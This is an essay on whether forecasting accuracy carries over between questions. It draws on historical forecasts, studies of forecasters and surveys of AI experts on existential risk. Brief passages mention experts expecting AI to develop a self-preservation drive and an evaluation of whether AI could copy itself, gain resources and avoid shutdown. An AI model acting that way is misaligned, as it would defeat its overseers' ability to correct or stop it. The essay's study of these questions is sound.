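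Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the Simon-Ehrlich bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats each metal and decade separately and finds a roughly even split. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* measures prices by how long someone has to work to buy the metal. Wages have risen, and by that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the time.

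These percentages are less precise than they look. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Ten tosses of a fair coin will often split six to four in one direction or the other.

The bet was also a poor test of what the two men believed. Ehrlich thought that growing demand would eventually exhaust the planet's resources, and Simon thought that higher prices would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. Both are long-run claims, and a recession or a war can easily move prices for ten years. Our World in Data sides with Simon for a better reason than the result of the bet. The metals cost about as much now as in 1900, although the world produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year.

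Some of Simon's supporters concluded too much from his victory. Kiel and colleagues object to using one lucky decade as an argument against environmental regulation. Cheaper tin in 1990 was not evidence that factories could safely keep polluting rivers.

### The American oil peak

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an oil industry meeting in March 1956 that American oil production would soon peak. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, begins from the fact that the production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. If P(t) is the amount produced in year t, and Q is all the oil that anyone will ever recover, then

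∫ P(t) dt = Q,

so the area under the production curve is fixed. Hubbert put Q at 150 billion barrels for the United States, of which Americans had already used a little over 50 billion. Production was still rising, and old fields take decades to run down, so there was room for only a few more years of growth. He drew the curve by hand and got a peak in about 1965. If Q was really 200 billion, the peak would come in about 1970.

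U.S. oil production peaked in 1970. According to Deming, it fell from 3.5 billion barrels that year to 1.8 billion in 2008. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, let companies extract oil from shale. Production passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019.

Hubbert stated the assumption that later failed. His estimate of total recoverable oil, Q, counted only what companies could extract "by present techniques", which left about two-thirds of the oil in the ground. He expected better techniques to slow the decline after the peak, not reverse it. Yet his own paper described such a reversal in Illinois, where oil production peaked around 1910, declined for 25 years, then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940 after prospectors began using seismographs.

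Deming argues that the model was flawed from the beginning because Hubbert admitted that a production curve could have several peaks. This seems unfair to the forecast for 1970. Hubbert argued that no new technique arriving in the next 10 or 15 years was likely to change the date of the peak much, and none did. That argument was much weaker over half a century. He first expected world production to peak in about 2000, and Rose reports in *M. King Hubbert and the Myth of "Peak Oil"* that he later changed this to about 1995. Production was still rising in 2018. His forecasts for American natural gas also failed.

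Hubbert's remedy was nuclear power, which he thought could replace fossil fuels for a very long time. He also influenced policy after 1970. President Carter told Americans in 1977 that oil and gas were "simply running out", and Rose reports that officials used Hubbert's forecasts to justify refusing subsidies to companies looking for oil in the United States.

Carter's administration also removed Vincent McKelvey, the head of the US Geological Survey, who had long disputed Hubbert's figures. McKelvey believed technology would keep adding to the recoverable supply, and under him the Survey estimated that the country had as much as 590 billion barrels, enough to last past the end of the century. He was right about technology, but American production fell for more than thirty years and the country relied heavily on imports. Hubbert's forecast was therefore more useful for planning for 1985,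 although McKelvey's was more useful for 2015.

### The 2008 crash and the inflation that did not follow

The American stockbroker Peter Schiff gave one of the best-known warnings of the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2006 he said on television, "I see a real financial crisis coming for the United States", and that December he predicted that house prices would crash in 2007. Other guests laughed at him. He correctly argued that Americans had borrowed far too much against houses whose prices could not last.

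Late in 2009, Schiff forecast a currency crisis that would send consumer prices "absolutely ballistic", perhaps by 2011 or 2012. Marc Faber, a Swiss investor who had also warned of a bubble before the crash, told Bloomberg in May 2009 that he was "100% sure that the U.S. will go into hyperinflation." American consumer prices rose by about 1.8% a year from 2010 to 2019, and did not rise by as much as 4% in any of those years.

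Both men were reacting to a real policy of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which was buying bonds with newly created money. The total of cash and bank reserves grew from under $0.9 trillion in August 2008 to about $4 trillion in 2014. This would have pushed up prices quickly only if banks had lent much more and people had spent it. Instead, banks kept most of the new money on deposit at the Federal Reserve, which had begun paying them interest on it, and households paid off debts while unemployment reached 10%. Both men could have checked the recent example of Japan, whose central bank had created reserves on a large scale from 2001 to 2006 without causing inflation.

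Predicting the crash did not require predicting inflation. The economist Nouriel Roubini had also predicted the crisis, but in late 2008 he warned that prices might fall. An investor who trusted the people who predicted the crisis would have had to choose between his forecast and the inflation forecast.

Schiff advised clients to get out of the dollar and buy gold and foreign shares. In 2008 frightened investors all over the world bought dollars, and foreign shares fell further than American ones. Gold did better, but many of his clients still lost heavily in the crisis he had warned them about.

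Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, after a pandemic, very large government payments to households and a war that raised energy prices. Someone who had expected high inflation by 2012 deserves little credit, because a person who keeps predicting it will be right sooner or later.

### Alcohol and Prohibition

American temperance reformers had a strong case about the harms of alcohol. In 1830 the average American adult drank about seven gallons of pure alcohol a year, nearly three times as much as today. Reformers said that drinking ruined people's health, led men to beat their wives and kept families poor. Later research confirmed most of these claims, and the World Health Organization now attributes about 2.6 million deaths a year to alcohol. Some other temperance claims were false, such as the claim that drunkards could burst into flames.

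The American temperance movement first asked people to drink less, then asked them to stop, and finally persuaded the country to ban the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. The evangelist Billy Sunday celebrated by promising that prisons would become factories.

Nobody kept sales records for illegal alcohol, so economists have to estimate how much people drank during Prohibition. In 1991, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel did this using deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years.

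Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes, killed 29.5 of every 100,000 American men in 1911 and 10.7 in 1929. National Prohibition, which began in 1920, could not have caused all of this decline, because much of it came earlier, while many states had their own bans and the war restricted brewing. Angela Dills and Miron later estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10–20%.

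The effect on crime is also uncertain. Bootlegging made criminals such as Al Capone rich, and they killed one another over it. The recorded homicide rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933, but the national figures did not include every state until 1933, and some of the states added late were violent. The economist Emily Owens compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that demographic changes explain most of the trend in murders.

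Prohibition reduced drinking and probably saved some lives. But it came nowhere near ending alcohol's harms, and it created new ones, including deaths from badly made liquor. The reformers had good evidence that alcohol was dangerous, but much less evidence that millions of people would obey a law against selling it. Before the amendment passed, William Howard Taft, a former president, had warned that criminals would take over the trade. The country repealed the amendment in 1933.

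### Sewers and bad air

In 1842 Edwin Chadwick, an English civil servant, published a report on why the poor in industrial towns died so young. He blamed filth and recommended drains, sewers and clean water. He was right that filthy districts had more disease and that cleaning them would help. He explained the link by miasma, the theory that rotting matter gives off poisonous air. In 1846 he told a parliamentary committee that "all smell is, if it be intense, immediate acute disease".

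At first the theory did serious damage. To get rid of the smell, London's authorities had people empty their cesspools into sewers that ran into the Thames, from which several companies drew the city's drinking water. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849.

The physician John Snow suspected that water, rather than air, spread cholera, and in 1854 he found a way to test the two explanations. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London, often to neighbouring houses, so their customers breathed the same air. One company took its water from the dirty part of the Thames, and the other had recently moved its intake upstream. Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's.

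In the summer of 1858, when the stench of the Thames became unbearable, most officials still believed that disease came from miasma, or foul air. Parliament paid for a huge new sewer system that carried the waste far downstream. Cholera returned in 1866, mainly in a part of East London that the system did not yet serve, but after that it never caused another major epidemic in the city. In 1884 Robert Koch announced that he had identified the bacterium responsible.

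The sewers worked because human waste is the source of both the smell and the germs, so removing it to get rid of the smell also got rid of the germs. But infected water can be clear and odorless, so the miasma theory, though useful for deciding where to build sewers, was a poor guide to where to empty them.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland reasoned that for this very reason CFCs would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break off chlorine atoms. Each atom would then destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

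Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Other scientists could check the steps one at a time. James Lovelock's measurements had already indicated that most of the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1976, balloon instruments found chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first reaction, in the stratosphere. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss were less stable, varying between about 2% and 17% over the following decade.

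In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. The warning had been too mild because the models included reactions between gases but not those on the surfaces of icy cloud particles over the poles, where chlorine becomes far more destructive.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it phased out CFCs almost completely. A 2022 United Nations assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 simulation of a world that had never regulated CFCs, Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. The replacement gases turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

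This remedy had advantages that Prohibition lacked. A few companies made nearly all the CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. People wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold.

### Which claims failed

| | What held up | What failed | The assumption that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich | Fast population growth | Famine killing hundreds of millions | Food production could not keep up |
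| Hubbert | US oil peak around 1970 | Lasting US decline, world peak around 2000 | Extraction techniques would change little |
| Schiff | Housing and financial crash | Very high inflation by about 2012 | New bank reserves would soon become spending |
| Temperance reformers | Alcohol's harms | A ban would nearly end them | Most people would obey |
| Sanitary reformers | Filth causes disease, sewers prevent it | Poisonous air as the cause | What smells is what infects |
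| Molina and Rowland | CFCs destroy ozone, a ban stops the damage | Early estimates of the loss | Only reactions between gases matter |

Ehrlich, Hubbert, Schiff and the temperance reformers were wrong about how people would behave once circumstances changed. Farmers planted new wheat varieties, drillers learned to extract oil from shale, bankers held on to their reserves and bootleggers began selling alcohol. The claims that held up were mostly about a trend already under way or a harm that people could already observe. The sanitary reformers and the chemists were wrong about a physical process, but their remedies still worked because each removed the source of the trouble.

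Any failed forecast has a false assumption somewhere, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence that forecasts fail because of gaps in their arguments. The evidence is stronger when someone pointed out the gap beforehand, as Taft did for Prohibition and Snow did for miasma. Richard Gonzalez, an oil economist, also objected in 1957 that better techniques and new discoveries would make estimates like Hubbert's look low.

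Critics find weak links in sound arguments too, so finding one is not enough to show that an argument is wrong. CFC manufacturers complained for years that nobody had proved the ozone theory. The chemists had an advantage because researchers measured the disputed steps. Ehrlich's argument depended just as heavily on harvests, and by 1968 harvests were already providing evidence against it.

A gap in an argument doesn't show which way the conclusion is wrong. Leaving out the polar clouds made the ozone forecast too optimistic. Someone who finds a gap in the case for AI takeover has reason to be less sure of the estimate, but the missing piece could make takeover either more or less likely.

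The case for takeover contains assumptions of both kinds. One is that companies will keep building more capable systems without adequate precautions. This is a claim about how people respond to danger, and such claims have a poor record in these cases. Another is that training does not reliably give an AI the aims its developers intended. This is a claim about how the systems work, which makes it closer to the chemistry of chlorine. Researchers can test it on existing systems, though more powerful ones might differ.

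### Choosing the examples

In 2025 the blogger algon33 argued in *The doomers were right* that many of the people behind old scares had been correct. For instance, algon33 thinks critics of television and the internet were right that these would damage people's ability to read complex works. The post was a reply to people who dismiss AI risk, who often list old scares as predictions that never came true.

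A LessWrong user called titotal, who also wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, answered with a list of failed predictions. The Rapture predicted for the previous month had not arrived. The Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, had not caused mass death in 2000. Legal gay marriage had not led to legal bestiality. titotal argued that anyone can pick examples for either side, and that only an unbiased collection of cases could show whether people tend to exaggerate new dangers.

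titotal is right about this, though other commenters had reasonable replies. One thought the essay was only meant to counter a general feeling that prophets of doom are always wrong, for which a few counterexamples are enough. Another distinguished warnings of moral decline from warnings of extinction. Most of algon33's examples are warnings of decline, and whether those came true depends partly on what one values. A critic of television who was right about reading tells us little about whether AI could kill everyone.

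Y2K is harder to judge than titotal's list suggests, because programmers spent years fixing the bug. One commenter recalled hearing that countries which did little also had few problems, which would mean the danger was exaggerated. Others answered that those countries had fewer old computers and used software that Western companies had already repaired. A warning that people heed early enough can look like a false alarm. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, the ozone hole might never have formed, and Molina and Rowland's warning might now be listed as a failed prediction of doom.

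Ehrlich, Hubbert and the others are not a fair sample, and neither are the examples on either side of that dispute. Their stories are famous partly because they combine success and failure so neatly, while forecasters who were wrong about everything are usually forgotten. Anyone who picks them today, or decides which of their predictions was the headline one, also knows how they turned out. Many people would say that Ehrlich's headline prediction was famine, which would put him with the forecasters who were simply wrong.

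Six cases would be too few to estimate how often such remedies work, even if they had been drawn at random. The remedy clearly worked in two of them, sewers and CFCs. In a random sample, that result would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 78% for the share of such remedies that work.

A fairer method would be to fix the list before looking at the outcomes, as Luu did with Wikipedia's futurists. A researcher could take every warning that reached the front page of a few newspapers in, say, 1970, record each claim and proposed remedy separately, and then check what happened. Nobody seems to have done this for reform movements, so we don't know how often a movement that is right about a trend is also right about the danger or the remedy. Ehrlich's case shows that a correct claim about a trend can come with a disastrous remedy, and the ozone case shows that a warning can be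 right about both the problem and the remedy, but neither is a reason to expect the same outcome from the next warning.

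## Experiments and surveys on whether accuracy and opinions carry over

Researchers can collect many forecasts from the same people and measure how often those who are right about one thing are right about another. They can also measure whether people assume that accuracy carries over, which is a separate question because people might assume it even if it were false.

### Forecasters who call rare events

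*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) draws on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. One economist correctly called six unusual outcomes, more than anyone else, but was off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists (Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict a bout of high inflation. He got the idea from a visit to a Californian clothing company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

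Denrell and Fang also found a similar result in two laboratory experiments. The people whose wild predictions came true were, on average, the worst predictors.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives the statistical reason. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to a single sign predict them often, so they make many of the extreme predictions that come true.

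An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose inflation averages 2% and varies around that with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Forecasters see an indicator of next quarter's inflation, which has errors of the same size. A very high reading is then probably due partly to error, and the best forecast is closer to the average:

forecast = 2% + w × (reading − 2%),

w = variance of inflation / (variance of inflation + variance of the error) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

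A careful forecaster therefore predicts inflation of 4% or more only when the indicator reads at least 6%. An impulsive forecaster, who takes the indicator at face value, predicts it whenever the reading is at least 4%. The table below shows the results if both inflation and the indicator's errors follow a normal distribution. The last row adds a careful forecaster whose indicator has errors half as large.

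| Forecaster | Extreme quarters they called | Extreme calls that came true | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 64% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Careful | 6% | 61% | 0.5 |
| Careful, with a better indicator | 40% | 72% | 0.2 |

Using the same indicator, the impulsive forecaster calls ten times as many extreme quarters as the careful one, despite being much less accurate overall. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just called an extreme quarter has a 0.64 / 0.70, or about 91%, chance of being impulsive. The earlier calculation, in which one correct prediction doubled the observer's trust, assumed that reliable sources score more hits. For rare events, less reliable sources can score more hits, and a hit should then reduce trust.

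This would not happen if forecasters differed only in how much they knew. Denrell contrasts trading shares, where results vary a lot for reasons other than skill, with the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck. But the last row of the table suggests that knowledge is hard to recognise from hits alone, because even the best-informed forecaster correctly predicts fewer extreme quarters than the impulsive one. False alarms distinguish them much better, because most of the impulsive forecaster's extreme predictions fail, while most of the others' come true.

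In a hostile post on the blog Daily Speculations, a critic complains that the Wall Street Journal data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the main result is partly built into the measure. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and anyone whose predictions are often that far from the average will tend to have large errors. The second complaint is less damaging than it sounds, because the theory predicts roughly this pattern. The first is fair, since three years is a short time and the economist with six hits is only one person.

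Fast AI growth also differs from a quarter of high inflation because it has continued for many years. Someone who predicted it in 2015 after overreacting to one impressive demonstration would probably have made other bold claims about AI since then, many of which would have failed. To tell whether a forecaster was insightful or just excitable, an observer should therefore look for such failures.

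After the 2008 financial crisis, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this is a bad way to judge forecasters, because if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who wrongly predicts a crisis in a good year loses little, because hardly anyone notices. Predictions of human extinction are an exception, since nobody would be left to reward a correct one.

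### Experts with one big idea

In the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began a much larger study of political forecasting. Gardner reports in *clear confident and wrong* that almost 300 economists, political scientists and other experts made almost 28,000 predictions about subjects such as growth, elections and wars. Tetlock then waited to see how the predictions turned out.

Experts typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, for instance that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock checked whether outcomes they called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, and whether they gave higher probabilities to outcomes that happened than to those that didn't. On average they were about as accurate as random guessing, and they did little better in their own field than outside it.

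But a small group of experts did somewhat better than chance, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes. Tetlock called them foxes and the less accurate experts hedgehogs, after an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained as much as they could with one theory. They did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, where they had the most material to fit into it. Foxes combined many sources and had less confidence in their forecasts. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, Tetlock describes the high scorers as "skeptical of grand schemes".

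MIRI's worldview resembles a hedgehog's in some ways, since its conclusions about takeover, alignment and policy rest on a few principles about minds that pursue goals. The opposite view, that AI is a normal technology and will spread like earlier ones, can also be a hedgehog's theory. Tetlock's result is a reason to be wary of both, but it is an average over hundreds of experts, and one big idea will sometimes be correct. The result also suggests that habits of thought carry over between subjects better than a particular theory does.

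Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope found better evidence that skill carries over, at least between similar questions. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), they asked 208 academic experts, as well as students and an online sample, to predict how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a task. People who predicted some of the results more accurately were somewhat more accurate on others, especially among the non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope could pick out non-experts who then outperformed the experts on results not used in the selection.

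These forecasts were all about one kind of experiment, and the forecasters gave many answers that the researchers could check. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted AI's scores on several mathematics tests should be good at predicting its score on the next one. But nobody in these studies forecast a trend and then judged an untested claim about how machines will behave, so we are still guessing when we assume, as we did earlier, an even chance that success at predicting growth is evidence about alignment.

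### Whom people ask about shapes

People may trust someone on an unfamiliar subject for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested this by asking American volunteers to guess whether coloured shapes were "blaps". The researchers had chosen the blaps at random, so the volunteers could do no better than chance. Between shapes, the volunteers said whether they agreed with political statements, such as the claim that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics.

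After each answer, volunteers saw how one of four supposed participants had answered. These were computer programs, each with a picture of an animal. Two agreed with the volunteer on 80% of the political statements, and the other two on 20%. One program in each pair was right about 80% of the shapes, and the other about 50%, no better than guessing.

The volunteers then judged 120 new shapes, expecting a bonus for doing well. For each shape, they could choose one of two programs and see its answer. The table shows which programs they chose in two experiments, and how they rated each program's competence from 0 to 100 in the first experiment.

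| Program | Rated competence at shapes | Share of choices, experiment 1 | Share of choices, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, accurate on shapes | 75 | 33% | 33% |
| Agrees on politics, guesses shapes | 69 | 30% | 27% |
| Disagrees on politics, accurate on shapes | 63 | 24% | 23% |
| Disagrees on politics, guesses shapes | 56 | 13% | 18% |

Volunteers rated the guesser that shared their politics as more competent at shapes than the accurate program that disagreed with them, even though they had seen both programs' results. In the first experiment, they also consulted the guesser more often. In the second, the difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in consultation was smaller than in the first and not significant.

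Choosing the guesser meant seeing an answer that was right 50% of the time instead of 80%. Someone who always chose the more accurate of the two programs offered would have seen correct answers 75% of the time, and someone who chose at random 65%. The volunteers' choices in the first experiment work out at 67%, so they gained only about a fifth of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Uncertainty may explain some of this shortfall, because they had watched each program judge only 20 shapes, but it doesn't explain why their mistakes favoured the programs that shared their politics.

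The effect might be weaker in ordinary life. Marks and colleagues kept only the volunteers who could reliably tell which programs agreed with them, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. People who pay less attention to politics may also be less influenced by it.

The experiment tested whether agreement makes someone look competent. Trusting a growth forecaster about alignment would be closer to finding someone's political opinions more persuasive because they are good at shapes, which the experiment did not test. Still, it suggests that readers will overrate the AI safety community's expertise if they already like the community and underrate that expertise if they don't. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged financial assets and watched others do the same. Participants gave others a lot of credit for correct judgments they had agreed with,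 but barely any for correct judgments they had disagreed with. Someone who expected slow AI progress may therefore give too little credit to people who expected it to be fast.

Forecasters can make a similar mistake about themselves. Chicago Booth describes research in which people bet on random events. Those who had been lucky tended to credit their skill, and the more they did so, the better they expected to do in future. They also thought they could help other people repeat their success.

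### Two outlooks among AI experts

Opinions about AI also tend to be correlated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI.

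Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted very capable AI sooner. People in the second cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

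Respondents did not all fit neatly into one cluster. Before reading anything about safety, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Many experts knew little about the arguments for worrying. Instrumental convergence is the term for MIRI's point that an AI would benefit from more resources whatever its target. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

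Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The correlations are also modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

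Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped settle this. Respondents read one of four short passages (three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI), then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people continued after the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowledge of a field.

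The sample is another problem. Only about one person in ten replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their average answers could be quite unrepresentative of the field.

### Correlated opinions and correlated facts

One of Field's statements was that very capable AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. People who agreed with it also tended to hold several of the other sceptical opinions. Someone who now knows that growth was fast might conclude that those other opinions are probably wrong too.

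Suppose a 2015 survey of 100 experts had found that 40 expected both fast growth and hard alignment, 40 expected neither, 10 expected only fast growth and 10 expected only hard alignment. Of the 50 who expected fast growth, 80% thought alignment would be hard, against 20% of the others. Growth then turned out to be fast. The 80% would still be the share of those 50 experts who expected hard alignment, not the probability that alignment is hard given fast growth.

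But the 80% describes the experts rather than AI, and the survey could have had the same result even if they had all thought the speed of growth made no difference to alignment. They might have read the same writers and accepted both claims, or both claims might have appealed to the same kind of person. They might also share an assumption. For example, someone who pictures AI as an agent may find both rapid progress and loss of control easier to imagine.

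The experts might also have noticed a real connection between fast growth and hard alignment. To find out, a researcher would have to ask each expert how likely alignment is to be hard if growth is fast, and how likely if growth is slow. If even the experts who expected slow growth thought hard alignment was more likely with fast growth, that would be some evidence of a connection, though only as good as their judgment.

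Clustered opinions do help predict how people will change their minds. Someone who comes to accept fast growth will probably start reading and talking to people who expected it, and may adopt their view of alignment without seeing any new evidence about it. If the 40 pessimists in the example all relied on one book, they are like the guru's followers, and their number adds little evidence.

### Where the arguments divide

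Survey answers don't show how people reason from one claim to another. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for this reasoning in conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

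Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for incompatible premises. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. Of the root disagreements, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Current facts made up 39% of the premises, so they were underrepresented among the root disagreements, while forecasts and causes were overrepresented.

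For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AI's risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements include a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and a causal question about whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. They also disagree about whether the countermeasures that followed earlier technologies are a useful precedent when a failure might be permanent.

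Evidence of fast growth bears on the first of the three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. This evidence could matter quite a lot, because four of their other disagreements depend on that one. But fast growth can still be gradual if it happens in many small steps that give people time to react to each one. The other two root disagreements would remain even if LeCun completely accepted Yampolskiy's forecast.

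The percentages count disagreements but don't measure how important each one is. Guests might also have reasons they didn't give on the podcast, and they are not a random sample of experts. Even so, the dispute about existential risk is probably not mainly about how fast AI will improve, because forecasts of all kinds, many of them not about speed, make up only a quarter of the root disagreements. In arguments about jobs, by contrast, forecasts account for almost half, so waiting to see what happens should settle more of the dispute.

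### Eight weeks of sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped to found, tried to find out which evidence would bring the two sides together. In 2023 it recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes eight weeks of discussion and forecasting. The worried group were all specialists in AI or its risks. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. An earlier, larger tournament by the same researchers also found that superforecasters were much less worried than AI specialists.

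At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their finding that values are not the main source of disagreement.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was yes and if it was no. Ordinary opinion surveys don't usually collect such conditional probabilities. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

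This suggests that people who disagree strongly about catastrophe don't expect news about capabilities to settle their disagreement. However, an average can hide a larger change if the surprising answer turns out to be right. The participants were also predicting their own reactions, and people may react more strongly to a real event than they expected to.

The two groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. This question includes milder outcomes than the first, so the figures are not directly comparable, but part of the disagreement seems to be about timing. Sceptics who gave a low figure for 2100 because they expected AI to advance slowly now have a good reason to raise it. Asking the same 22 people again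 would show how many were sceptical for that reason, and whether they have changed their minds as little as they predicted.

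## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters who estimated a low risk from AI because they expected slow progress made some forecasts that can now be checked against events. So did the AI researchers, company leaders and safety writers who disagreed with them. Nearly all of them underestimated AI progress, some by months and others by decades.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he checked his own forecasts and other people's. Many came from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast AI progress.

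| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length AI manages with 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
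| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

FrontierMath contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems. Todd expected more progress on both than most of the panel did, but he still thought AI would not reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

The last row is the worst miss. The 2054 figure is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. They were asked about unsolved problems like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of those, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd did little better, having given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

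He says he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard tests. If scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%.

Company leaders were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred, though not by much. Todd thought that treating their predictions of "within six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd graded his own forecasts, but this is less worrying than usual because his main finding is that he was wrong.

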